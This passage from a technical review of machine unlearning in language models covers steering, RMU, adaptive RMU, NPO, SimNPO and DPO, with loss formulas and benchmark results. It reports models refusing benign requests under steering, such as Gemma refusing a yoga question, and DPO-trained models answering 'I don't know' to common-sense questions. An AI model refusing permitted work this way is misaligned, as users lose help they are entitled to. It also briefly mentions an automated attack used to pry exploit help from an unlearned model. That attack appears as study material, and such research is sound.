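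One instruction asked for three ways in which yoga benefits physical health. Gemma 7B normally gave a list, but with the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous and strain the body. It made up a reason that suited the request rather than just giving a stock apology. The overall refusal scores are cruder, because they count any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, whether or not the rest makes sense.

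Removing the direction has the opposite effect and makes the models less likely to refuse.

Other behaviours respond less consistently. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to answers showing a given behaviour. For corrigibility, which here means the model accepting changes to itself, the probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. For sycophancy, subtracting the vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 0.60.

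They found no significant effect on MMLU, but this was only a rough check. They used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects and cut the answer options from four to two. With 570 questions and a chance score of 50%, a loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

Experiments on refusal also show that adding a direction discriminates poorly between inputs. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the researchers steered models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The unedited model had refused half of each kind. As the coefficient rose, the models refused more of both kinds, whichever of the paper's 11 refusal directions the researchers added. The researchers compare this to turning a single control knob.

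When steering a model to refuse, someone might accept some unnecessary refusals to get fewer harmful answers. A similar compromise is harder to accept in unlearning, because its whole purpose is to treat two kinds of text differently.

### Why steering does not unlearn

Dang and colleagues tested directly whether run-time steering can unlearn. They took the truth direction that they also used for RAd and RAb, and applied it to Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B while the models ran, with no change to the weights. In one set of runs they added the direction. In the other they subtracted along it. They varied the steering coefficient in both, which for subtraction gives:

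x′ = x − c(r·x)r

Setting c = 1 gives ordinary ablation, which removes the component. A larger c reverses the component's sign. In the worked example, c = 2 would change it from 2.2 to −2.2.

As expected, adding more of the direction raised TruthfulQA scores and subtracting more lowered them. But no coefficient made the models lose hazardous knowledge while keeping their other knowledge. WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed about the same or both fell.

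Successful unlearning in Zephyr-7B would lower WMDP accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, from 54.4% to about 25%, while keeping MMLU accuracy near its original 58.4%. Instead, weak steering leaves the model able to answer both sets of questions, and strong steering damages its ability to answer either.

Adding a direction shifts the activations on both sets of texts by the same amount. Let f be the activation on a text about dangerous viruses and g the activation on a text about soup. Adding the direction gives f + c·r and g + c·r, and the difference between them is still f − g. Ablation shifts each activation according to its component along r, so it separates the texts only if those components differ. If r tracks truthfulness, a true sentence about viruses and a true sentence about soup may have similar components, and ablation would then shift both by about the same amount.

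RAd uses the same target for the forget text, f + c·r, but its retain term penalises any change to g. If training succeeds, the difference between the two activations becomes f − g + c·r. The model then handles virus texts differently from soup texts because the training data labelled the first as text to forget and the second as text to retain. A fixed run-time edit does not use these labels.

This comparison also makes it unlikely that the truth direction was a bad choice. When Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with RAd and the same kind of direction, its WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 54.9%. Moving activations along the truth direction can evidently disrupt the model's answers to WMDP questions, as long as the movement is limited to the right texts.

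The experiment covers only one concept, and its two models are not independent tests because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The argument also has a gap, since the same edit can affect different inputs differently. When Turner and colleagues added their wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, the model got better at predicting sentences about weddings and stayed about as good at predicting unrelated ones. Perhaps a direction taken from the forget texts, instead of one for truthfulness, would have a similarly local effect.

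Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. They averaged the activations on the forget texts, removed the part shared with the retain texts, and subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activations. They also rescaled each activation to its original length to avoid disturbing later layers. Their full method uses a gate to apply the edit only to questions related to the forget texts, but in one experiment they removed the gate and steered every input.

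Without the gate, Llama-3.2-1B's score for general usefulness fell to 0.00, compared with 0.60 with it, and much of the output was gibberish. The larger Llama-3.2-3B lost less. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, its usefulness score was 0.52 without the gate, and the scores reported for the full method imply about 0.66 with it. Its forgetting score, for which higher is better, was 0.49 without the gate and 0.66 with it. The ungated edit still made the larger model forget, but it caused less forgetting and more loss of general ability than the gated edit.

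Besides removing the gate, Turani and colleagues replaced several vectors for different groups of forget texts with a single average. A further test on the 1B model helps separate the effects of these two changes. It kept the separate vectors but loosened the gate until the edit applied to many unrelated questions. Usefulness and fluency again got worse as the steering got stronger, which suggests that removing the gate caused much of the decline in the first experiment.

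*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), which studies how to make models forget facts about individual people, also concludes that steering should apply only to the material to be forgotten, and it describes a problem with large forget sets. Its steering direction is the average activation on the forget set minus the average on the retain set. As the forget set grows to include more people, its average approaches the average for everyone, and the direction contains less information about whom to forget. This should matter less for hazardous knowledge, since virology papers will differ on average from Wikipedia articles however many there are. It would become a problem if the aim were to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology, because those two averages could be close.

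The same paper objects that run-time steering is temporary and leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Writing the edit into the weights makes it permanent, but the outputs are exactly the same as with run-time steering, so the edit is no more selective. Adding a gate can make it more selective. Using one, Turani and colleagues made all three of their Llama models forget while keeping usefulness within 0.01 of its original score, although the forgotten facts remained in the weights.

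## Training the weights to move forget texts toward a target vector

A gate limits steering to the intended texts while the model runs, and representation misdirection aims for the same result through training. Researchers choose a target vector, then adjust the weights until activations on forget texts are close to the target while activations on other texts stay unchanged. The trained model needs no separate test for hazardous questions.

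### From CUT to RMU

The earliest form of the method, CUT, appeared in the first version of the WMDP paper in March 2024 and used an interpretable target. For a given hazardous topic, Li and colleagues subtracted the model's activation on "You are an expert at" that topic from its activation on "You are a novice at" it. They used the resulting vector to set the target for forget texts, presumably so that the model would process those texts as a novice would. The biology topics were WMDP's own question categories, and the cybersecurity topics were six phrases such as "malware analysis" and "penetration testing".

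The later version of the paper drops these prompts, uses a random vector instead, and renames the method RMU. Li and colleagues had come to think that the direction was not what made unlearning work. In Dang and colleagues' summary of their view, the more likely cause was the growth in the activations' norm, or length.

The scores fit that explanation. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 29.3% and RMU lowered it to 31.2%, with a similar drop in MMLU. But this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether the direction matters, because the two results come from different releases of the WMDP questions and the coefficient was 50 for CUT but 6.5 for RMU.

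### The two errors

RMU compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let x(t) be the trained model's activation for token t at the chosen layer, and x₀(t) the frozen copy's activation for the same token. Then:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖x(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖x(t) − x₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here u is the random vector, which has length 1, and c sets the length of the target.

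The original activation x₀ appears only in the retain term, so RMU trains the model to move every forget token's activation toward the same point, wherever it started. For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8), and suppose two forget tokens have activations (2, 1) and (−1, 3). RMU's target for both is (6, 8). RAd adds c·u to the original activation, so its targets would be (8, 9) and (5, 11), which preserve the difference between the two activations.

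Real training only gets RMU's forget error close to zero. If the error reached zero, the later layers would receive the same vector for every forget token. In a text made up entirely of such tokens, almost nothing about the content would get past the chosen layer.

For Zephyr-7B, the weight α on the retain error is 1,200, which offsets the very different sizes of the forget and retain errors. A forget activation at a distance of 6.5 from its target adds 6.5², or about 42, to the loss. A retain activation that shifts by only 0.19 adds about as much, because 1,200 × 0.19² is about 43. The large weight lets training move forget activations a long way while holding retain activations almost still.

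### One training step

In Zephyr-7B, the chosen layer is 7. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of forget text through the model as far as layer 7, and measure how far each activation is from c·u.
2. Run a batch of Wikipedia text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
3. Square the distances, average them, multiply the retain error by 1,200 and add the forget error.
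4. Calculate how the total would change with each trainable weight, and adjust those weights to reduce it.

Training steps alternate between biology and cybersecurity texts. Li and colleagues found that training layers 5, 6 and 7 was enough, and they changed only the MLPs because they believed these encode a model's knowledge. The released code changes only the last matrix in each MLP, which writes to the residual stream. In Zephyr-7B, these three matrices hold about 176 million of the model's 7.2 billion weights, or 2.4%. The loss doesn't depend on anything after layer 7, so training can skip the later layers to save memory.

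Training is short. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from some of the researchers behind RAd, used 500 steps with four texts per batch. Biology texts were truncated to 512 tokens and cybersecurity texts to 768, which gives at most about 1.3 million tokens of forget text if the two subjects take equal turns.

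It may seem odd that so few weights can push one kind of text far away and leave another kind alone, when the same matrices process both. The gradient suggests how. Take the MLP at layer 7, which multiplies an intermediate vector a by its last matrix W and adds the result to the stream. For one forget token, gradient descent changes W by a multiple of:

(c·u − x) aᵀ

Each column of W is the vector that one intermediate unit adds to the MLP's output when it is active. This update moves each column in the direction of c·u − x, in proportion to how active its unit was. Units that respond to virology papers therefore start to add the random vector to the output. If a unit also responds to Wikipedia articles, its new output disturbs the retain activations, and the retain term moves its column back toward its original value. The units that still add the random vector after training should be those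 that are active on forget texts and mostly inactive on Wikipedia.

This is inferred from the loss and covers only the last of the three layers, but it suggests why RMU has trouble with neighbouring subjects. A unit that responds to dangerous virology may respond just as strongly to a textbook introduction to viruses, and Wikitext contains few passages that would correct this during training.

### What the trained model does

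On ordinary text, the trained model behaves much as before. On a hazardous prompt, the trained MLPs add a large vector to the residual stream, which makes the activations at layer 7 much longer. Li and colleagues suggest that the later layers have difficulty processing these activations. The output is often incoherent. When they used an automated attack to try to get help with a browser exploit from a CUT-trained version of Yi-34B, the reply included "It happen, and errors are".

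The norm explanation has to account for the way models like Zephyr rescale each activation before using it. A long random vector therefore does damage by reducing the original activation's share of the rescaled result.

Training can leave little of the original activation. Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B using RAd with a fixed random vector, then compared its activations on WMDP with those of the original model. The cosine similarity was 0.11. A random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the original activation, so if training reached its target, the original activation was about 11% as long as the new one, and the random vector added to it was about nine times as long as the original.

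The model's WMDP score, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. RAd, which preserves the differences between forget tokens, and RMU, which tries to remove them, both bring the score close to chance. Making the original activation small relative to the random vector therefore seems to be enough to produce this drop. Later layers can't easily undo the effect, because their outputs are normally small relative to the random vector too.

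Dang, Pham and colleagues analyse the effect theoretically by assuming that every forget activation ends up at c·u plus a small random error. To a first approximation, the model's next-token scores then follow a normal distribution. Its mean is the set of scores that the later layers compute from c·u alone, and its spread depends on the size of the error and how strongly the later layers respond to it. The researchers conclude that the scores become random, and that a larger c could make them more random.

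Their assumptions seem to imply the opposite. The argument about c relies on the variance of c·u, which is proportional to c², but u is fixed once training begins. If only a small error varies, the scores should hardly vary, and the model should make nearly the same prediction after any hazardous text.

Their measurements fit this second reading rather well. They had Zephyr-7B write 30 tokens in answer to each of all 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, and recorded the highest score that any token received at each step. These scores were widely spread in the original model, but after RMU they bunched around a lower peak.

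Dang, Pham and colleagues take the lower maximum score as a sign of lower confidence. They may be right, but the maximum score measures confidence only indirectly, because adding 5 to the score of every token in the vocabulary would raise the maximum by 5 without changing any of the probabilities.

Nearly constant predictions would also explain why unlearned models score close to 25%. If the scores for A, B, C and D barely depend on the question, the model will tend to keep choosing the same letter. It will be right about a quarter of the time if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

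As Dang, Pham and colleagues raised the coefficient c, WMDP accuracy fell faster, and the activations on forget texts lined up more closely with u, until most had a cosine similarity close to 1. MMLU accuracy also fell. The coefficient therefore has to be large enough to override the activations on forget texts without affecting too much other text.

### Why the vector has to stay fixed

RMU draws its random vector once, before training starts. Using Zephyr-7B and RAd, Dang and colleagues compared a fixed random vector with one redrawn at every step, and found that redrawing it almost completely prevented unlearning.

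| Model | WMDP | MMLU | Cosine similarity to original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | – |
| RAd, fixed vector | 26.5% | 56.4% | 0.11 |
| RAd, new vector each step | 53.1% | 58.2% | 0.98 |

With a new vector each time, the activations hardly moved, and the model kept nearly all its hazardous knowledge.

Dang and colleagues attribute this to gradient cancellation. They argue that successive random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the updates push the activations in conflicting directions and undo one another. This is roughly right, but pushes at right angles don't cancel by themselves, since two of them combine into a diagonal push.

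What brings the activations back is the rest of the target. Let f be the original activation, so that RAd's target is f + c·u. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, its average is the zero vector. Averaged over all the vectors that training might draw, the forget error is:

average of ‖x − (f + c·u)‖² = ‖x − f‖² + c²

The final c² is a constant that training cannot reduce. The other part is smallest when x = f, which means leaving the activation unchanged. Redrawing the vector thus turns the forget term into a second retain term, because the random pushes average out while the pull back toward f remains at every step.

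The same calculation gives a different result for RMU, whose target leaves out f. If RMU's random vectors u averaged to zero, the error would be smallest at x = 0, so training would shrink the forget activations instead of preserving them. But they don't average to zero, because of how Li and colleagues draw them.

### How random the random vector is

Using a random vector should disrupt the forget texts without also making the model, say, more cheerful or more inclined to refuse. That requires the vector to have almost no component along the directions for such concepts. Dang and colleagues' bound on the dot product makes this very likely. Let r be a concept vector and u a random vector, both of length 1 in a space with d dimensions, with u equally likely to point anywhere. For a tolerance ε:

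probability that |u·r| ≤ ε is at least 1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 entries. With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 4,095 × 0.0025 / 2, or about 5.12. Since exp(−5.12) is about 0.006, the probability is at least 1 − 0.012, or 98.8%.

The dot product u·r behaves like any single entry of u, because we can rotate the space so that r lies along that entry's axis. The squares of all 4,096 entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has a size of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The tolerance of 0.05 is more than three times that. Under a normal approximation, the probability of staying within the tolerance is about 99.9%, so the bound is fairly loose.

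The guarantee also covers only one concept at a time. Among 1,000 concept vectors, one or two would typically have a dot product with u outside this range, though even those dot products would usually be small. The bound can be uninformative for a much smaller model. With 512 dimensions and the same tolerance, it gives a probability below zero.

The proof requires a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction, but RMU's vector u doesn't meet this requirement. Li and colleagues draw each entry of u from the numbers between 0 and 1, then rescale the vector to length 1. None of its entries can be negative, so u can point in only a tiny fraction of all directions.

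To see how much this matters, let o be the direction whose entries are all equal. Numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have an average of 1/2, and their squares have an average of 1/3. Before rescaling, the vector therefore has a length of about √(d/3), and its entries add up to about d/2. This gives:

u·o ≈ (d/2) / (√d · √(d/3)) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

For a second vector u′ drawn in the same way, the products of matching entries average 1/4, so:

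u·u′ ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 0.75

In 4,096 dimensions, every RMU vector lies about 30 degrees from o, and any two lie about 41 degrees apart, whereas two uniformly random directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Repeating RMU with a new random vector therefore tests a similar direction, so similar scores across runs would be poor evidence that the direction doesn't matter.

The guarantee about concepts also changes. The dot product of an RMU vector with a concept vector r is about 0.87 times o·r, give or take roughly 0.01. If r has almost no component along o, it is still nearly at right angles to the RMU vector. But a concept with a component of 0.2 along o would have an overlap of about 0.17 with every vector RMU is likely to draw, so a new draw would not help. There is no reason to expect a concept to lie along o, so the practical risk is probably small. Subtracting the average of u's entries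 from each entry before rescaling u would remove the problem.

RMU's vectors average about 0.87·o, so with c = 6.5, redrawing u at every step would on average push the forget activations toward a vector of length 5.6 along o. Based on this arithmetic, RMU would probably still unlearn, because the activations would have a consistent target. The failure in Dang and colleagues' experiment, which used RAd, may therefore not carry over to RMU in its published form. That failure also suggests that their own random vectors did average to about zero, as their proof assumes.

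The choice would matter more in some other models. GPT-2, for example, subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from every entry before attention or the MLP uses it. This removes the component along o, which leaves an RMU vector with half its length. Zephyr-7B rescales activations without subtracting the mean, so it keeps the component along o.

### Deeper layers and adaptive RMU

RMU with a coefficient c of 6.5 works better at early layers than at late ones. Dang, Pham and colleagues applied it with this value to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. The model unlearned well at layers 3 to 10 and poorly from layer 11 onward.

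The lengths of the activations explain much of this. In the early layers, activations on forget texts started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they started out longer than 6.5 and stayed about the same length, and the forget error never decreased properly.

The gradient of the loss points toward the target whether the activation has to be lengthened or shortened, so the difference probably comes from what the MLPs have to write. To reach a distant target, they can add nearly the same large vector to every forget token, because the original activation has little effect on the result. To reach a target shorter than the activation, they have to cancel most of what earlier layers have written, which differs from token to token, and three retrained matrices may not be able to do that.

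Dang, Pham and colleagues also added fixed noise to the average forget activation and measured the relative change in the output of later layers. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, the change was smaller at deeper layers, which is another sign that a late edit needs a larger vector. They support this with a derivation of the best value of c, but it is less convincing than the measurements because it treats the forget activations as fixed and looks for the c that makes the target's effect on later layers most similar to theirs. RMU instead fixes c and moves the activations.

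Their solution, adaptive RMU, makes the target's length depend on the activation:

L_forget = average of ‖x − β·‖x₀‖·u‖²

Here ‖x₀‖ is the length of the original model's activation on the forget text, and β is a constant. They tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5, so the target is five times as long as the original activation, whatever the layer. The retain term stays the same.

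With this change, unlearning worked at most layers. At layers 11 to 31, WMDP accuracy was lower than with ordinary RMU by an average of 15.6 points in biology and 9.6 in cybersecurity. At layers 3 to 10, where ordinary RMU already worked, the differences were 13.1 and 3.6 points.

These averages may overstate adaptive RMU's benefit, because the comparison holds c at 6.5 for every layer. Someone using ordinary RMU at layer 20 would choose a larger c. Adaptive RMU's practical advantage is that one value of β can serve every layer, while c needs a new search at each. Dang, Pham and colleagues make this argument, and acknowledge that they still had to find β by trial and error.

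At layer 7, where RMU normally operates, the gain is modest. Adaptive RMU brought Zephyr-7B to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both for ordinary RMU, but it also lowered the MMLU score to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%. Ordinary RMU's biology and cybersecurity scores were already near 25%, so there was little room for improvement. Adaptive RMU's target vector may also have been longer than ordinary RMU's, since five times the original activation's length exceeds 6.5 whenever that length is above 1.3. In that case, raising c in ordinary RMU might have lowered the WMDP and MMLU scores in the same way.

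*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes another team's use of adaptive RMU in a competition on removing sensitive information from language models. The team compared the effects of unlearning at different layers, and its entry came fourth with both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. The method is therefore useful for more than removing hazardous scientific knowledge, although the ranking only compares it with the other entries.

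## How this differs from training on the model's outputs

RMU computes its loss from the model's activations at layer 7. Output-loss methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and lower them for text in the forget set. Some of RMU's advantages come from working on activations, but others come from features that an output loss can also have.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a forget passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is:

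L_GA = average over forget passages of log π

Gradient ascent pushes a token's score down harder as the token becomes less likely. For a token with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to its score is 1 − p, so the signal passed back from that score to the weights has strength 1 − p. This is only 0.01 for a memorised token with p = 0.99, but it grows to 0.99 once p has fallen to 0.01. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so it slows down as it succeeds.

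The loss also has no lower bound. It is −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −13.8 when p is one in a million, and it keeps falling long after the model has stopped producing the text.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors. They tested statistically whether the model's answers differed from those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. The model also lost its general usefulness and wrote gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but the best step to stop at varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

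Training a model to forget a few authors can ruin its grammar because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, many tokens in a forget set have nothing to do with the unwanted knowledge. Gradient ascent on a virology paper lowers the probability not only of gene names but also of "the" and "of", which the model needs everywhere.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in image classifiers. Most runs either broke the model or barely changed it. A few runs seemed to forget a set of ten random images, but identifying them required comparing them with retrained models, and unlearning is supposed to make retraining unnecessary.

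They blame the statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. If the forget set is chosen at random, a model retrained without it will do about as well on the forgotten images as on any new ones, so pushing the unlearned model's accuracy on them towards zero makes it less like the retrained model. This applies less to hazardous knowledge, where low accuracy is the aim and the forget texts are far from random. Dependence is still a more general concern, though, because dangerous virology and ordinary virology have a lot in common.

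Gradient ascent has some theoretical support. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of a carefully chosen size can unlearn successfully in linear models and small two-layer networks. Nobody has a comparable rule for choosing the step size in a large language model.

### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but eases off on passages that the model has already largely forgotten. Let π₀ be the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the passage, and let q = π/π₀. Zhang and colleagues use the loss:

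L_NPO = average of (2/β) · log(1 + q^β)

Its gradient is the gradient of log π multiplied by a weight:

w = 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

At the start q = 1, so w = 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As q falls, so does w, and the loss cannot fall below zero. The constant β sets how quickly w falls as q falls. With β = 0.1, the value that Dang and colleagues use, w is 0.67 when the passage is a thousand times less likely than at the start, and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely.

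Those factors are less extreme than they sound, because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Halving the probability of every token in a 100-token answer makes the answer 2^100 times less likely, which lowers w to about 0.002. In a five-token answer, the same change lowers w only to 0.83.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples, gradient ascent moves the parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, while NPO moves them a distance that grows only with the logarithm of that number. Logistic regression is much simpler than a language model, but the result fits their TOFU experiments, where NPO's forgetting levelled off instead of collapsing.

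Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO slows down too late. In the first pass through the forget set, most of the weights they measured were close to 1, so NPO can do some of the same damage as gradient ascent before it slows down. NPO also initially pushes hardest on long answers, because the gradient of log π adds up over tokens. A 100-token answer at first gets about 20 times the total push of a five-token one, even though Fan and colleagues argue that long answers are easier to forget. When the task was to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, NPO's p-value was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

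Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for length. For a passage of n tokens, let p̄ = π^(1/n), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Leaving out an optional margin, which they usually set to zero, the loss and the weight are:

L_SimNPO = average of (2/β) · log(1 + p̄^β)

w = (1/n) · 2p̄^β / (1 + p̄^β)

Every passage now counts about equally at the start of training, whatever its length. But the same β reduces the updates much less than in NPO, because p̄ describes one average token and q a whole passage. With β = 0.1, the second factor of w doesn't fall to one half until p̄ reaches 1 in 59,049, which is below the 1 in 32,000 chance of guessing a token at random from Zephyr-7B's vocabulary. Dang and colleagues set β to 0.1 for both methods, so the SimNPO in their comparison is close to gradient ascent with each passage's gradient divided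 by its length. Protecting the model therefore depends mostly on the retain term.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. Zhang and colleagues' NPO model, trained with a retain term, gave fluent but false answers to questions about authors it had been trained to forget, in the same form as the true answers. Fan and colleagues show cases where an NPO model repeated the same text over and over.

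### Supplying an answer

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For unlearning, the rejected answer is the forget text and the preferred answer is a refusal such as "I don't know". Let a be the model's probability for the refusal and a₀ the original model's. The loss is:

L_DPO = average of −(2/β) · log σ(β · [log(a/a₀) − log(π/π₀)])

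Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The gradient has two terms, one that raises the probability of the refusal and one that lowers the probability of the old answer. Both terms shrink as the gap between the two probabilities widens, so DPO limits its own updates, as NPO does.

The loss depends only on that gap, so a model can reduce it by making the refusal much more likely and the old answer only slightly less likely. The model can also learn to say "I don't know" to too many questions, because the forget term doesn't penalise refusing other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with DPO, or simply trained to reproduce "I don't know" answers, gave such replies to common-sense questions.

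DPO also needs a question to pair with the refusal. TOFU includes a question for every fact, but the hazardous forget sets are running text, such as biology papers, so the experimenter has to decide what the refusal should come after.

### Retain terms on the output

All these methods usually add a retain term. The simplest is the ordinary training loss on retain text, which raises that text's probability. The other two compare the trained model's next-token probabilities, π(v) for each token v in the vocabulary, with the original model's, π₀(v). Dang and colleagues use both:

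L_MSE = squared distance between the lists of log π(v) and log π₀(v)

L_KL = sum over v of π(v) · log(π(v)/π₀(v))

The squared error weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If a very unlikely token rises from a probability of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, its log-probability changes by 4.6, which adds about 21 to the squared error but only about 0.000005 to the KL divergence. Much of the squared error therefore comes from tokens the model would almost never write, while the KL divergence depends mostly on likely tokens and only weakly constrains the others.

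Protecting the retain text can also improve forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on NPO's retain term from 0 to 2, the model's answers about forgotten authors came closer to those of a retrained model. They suggest the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its facts. Forgetting got worse again at weights above 2.

Even with a retain term, the total loss in gradient ascent can fall without limit if the model can keep lowering the probability of the forget text while the loss on the retain text rises by only a limited amount.

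RMU's retain term constrains the model's internals more tightly than a retain term on its outputs does. RMU training leaves every layer after the seventh unchanged, so if the layer-7 activations on a retain text stay exactly the same, the output must too. An output retain term allows any internal change that doesn't change the output probabilities. Both kinds of term constrain the model only on the retain texts and on texts it handles similarly.

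### The approaches point by point

Closed-form edits calculate new weights directly from a formula. The weight-editing version of ablation is one example. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives another:

W′ = W − W·P_f·P_b

The matrix P_b removes the part of an activation that lies along the main directions found in harmless texts close to the hazardous subject. P_f then keeps only the part along the main directions found in hazardous texts, and the formula subtracts W's output for what is left. If an activation lies entirely along the harmless directions, P_b maps it to zero, so W′ gives the same output as W.

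The method lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 38.4% to 31.5% in Granite-4.2-3B, but only from 41.1% to 39.1% in Gemma-3-4B. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) edits a single matrix, typically in one MLP, starting from facts written as a subject, a relation and an object. This approach suits a list of separate facts better than a whole field such as virology.

| | Run-time steering | Closed-form edits | RMU-style training | Output-loss training |
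|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the loss is measured | Usually no loss | No loss, or a fit solved directly | Activations at one layer | Token probabilities |
| Gradients through the model | Usually none | None | Yes, back from the chosen layer | Yes, back from the output |
| Weights changed | None | Selected matrices | A few MLP matrices | Often all, but can be fewer |
| Target answer | Not needed | Usually not needed | Not needed, but needs a target vector | Needed for DPO only |
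| Output on forget topics | Depends on the direction | Depends on the edit | Often incoherent with a random target | Gibberish, false answers or "I don't know" |
| Switching it off | Delete the added code | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights |

The entries for run-time steering describe the usual recipe. Wollschläger and colleagues, for instance, used gradients to find their refusal directions.

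Researchers can choose which weights to train partly independently of the loss. For example, they could apply NPO to the same three matrices that RMU changes. However, a loss measured at layer 7 sends no gradient to later layers, while a loss measured on the output can change the last few layers. Training on the output might therefore stop a model from writing an answer that its earlier layers still compute.

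### Do representation methods avoid the damage?

Researchers often argue that working with activations avoids the damage gradient training does to general ability. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu et al., 2026) goes further, claiming that forgetting conflicts with usefulness only because most methods change the weights. Its method calculates a steering edit in closed form and applies it while the model runs.

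The argument doesn't hold for RMU, RAd or RAb, because they also use gradient training and protect other knowledge only through a penalty. Training will leave some error on the retain texts whenever this reduces the forget error by more. Zhai and colleagues make the same criticism of RMU, and Ronchetti lists it with gradient ascent and NPO as a method that harms legitimate knowledge close to the hazardous subject. In Dang and colleagues' comparison, RAd reduced MMLU accuracy slightly more than NPO and SimNPO did.

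RMU avoids gradient ascent's runaway behaviour because its target lies a finite distance away. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the activation approaches the target. But an output loss can also have a lower bound. NPO and SimNPO have one, and Ronchetti adds one to a version of gradient ascent by replacing the usual prediction loss ℓ with c·tanh(ℓ/c), which levels off at c, so further forgetting improves the objective less and less.

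Editing activations is not safe in itself either. Nullify protects the model by projecting its edit away from directions that retained prompts use. When Zhai and colleagues removed this projection and still steered only the activations, the model's general usefulness on TOFU fell from 0.62 to 0.36 at the best strength they found, and to 0.01 with stronger steering.

Gradient training can use the same protection, as *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) proves for projected updates. Suppose the retained activations entering a weight matrix all lie along (1, 0), and a gradient step would add (0.3, 0.5) to one row of the matrix. For a retained activation of (2, 0), this would change the output by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Removing the update's component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.5), which doesn't change that output. The output for a forget-text activation of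 (2, 1) still changes by 0.5.

If every update to every trained matrix has this property, the first edited matrix produces the same output as before on retained inputs. The next one therefore receives the same input, and so on through the model, so the final output is exactly the same whatever the step size. The guarantee covers only inputs whose activations lie within the protected directions at every trained matrix. Protecting these directions also limits unlearning more when hazardous and harmless texts use many of the same directions.

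Nullify leaves the weights alone, which avoids damaging them but erases nothing from them, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about methods that freeze the model and train an added module, because deactivating the module brings the content back. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the code, but if it releases the weights, anyone can run them without the edit.

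## Using a meaningful direction as the target

Li and colleagues gave RMU a random target because they thought the direction had little to do with forgetting. Dang and colleagues asked what else the direction might affect. If RMU works because a long vector overwhelms the original activation, any long vector should work, including one that represents a concept later layers can use. Their controllable side effect hypothesis therefore predicts that moving activations on forget texts toward a concept vector makes a model lose the hazardous knowledge, keep its general knowledge and shift its behaviour toward the concept. For example, a model trained to forget virology using the truth direction should also become more truthful about nutrition.

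The RAd experiments mostly show the predicted change in behaviour, although its size varies a lot and some of the controls failed. The RAb results are harder to interpret, partly because RAb does something quite different from what its name suggests.

### The two losses

Let x be the trained model's activation, x₀ the original model's activation on the same text, and r the concept vector, which has length 1. The two methods differ only in the forget term:

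RAd: L_forget = average over forget texts of ‖x − (x₀ + c·r)‖²

RAb: L_forget = average over forget texts of ‖x − (x₀ − c(x₀·r)r)‖²

Both methods add RMU's retain term, which penalises any movement on Wikitext, and weight the two terms by α_f and α_r.

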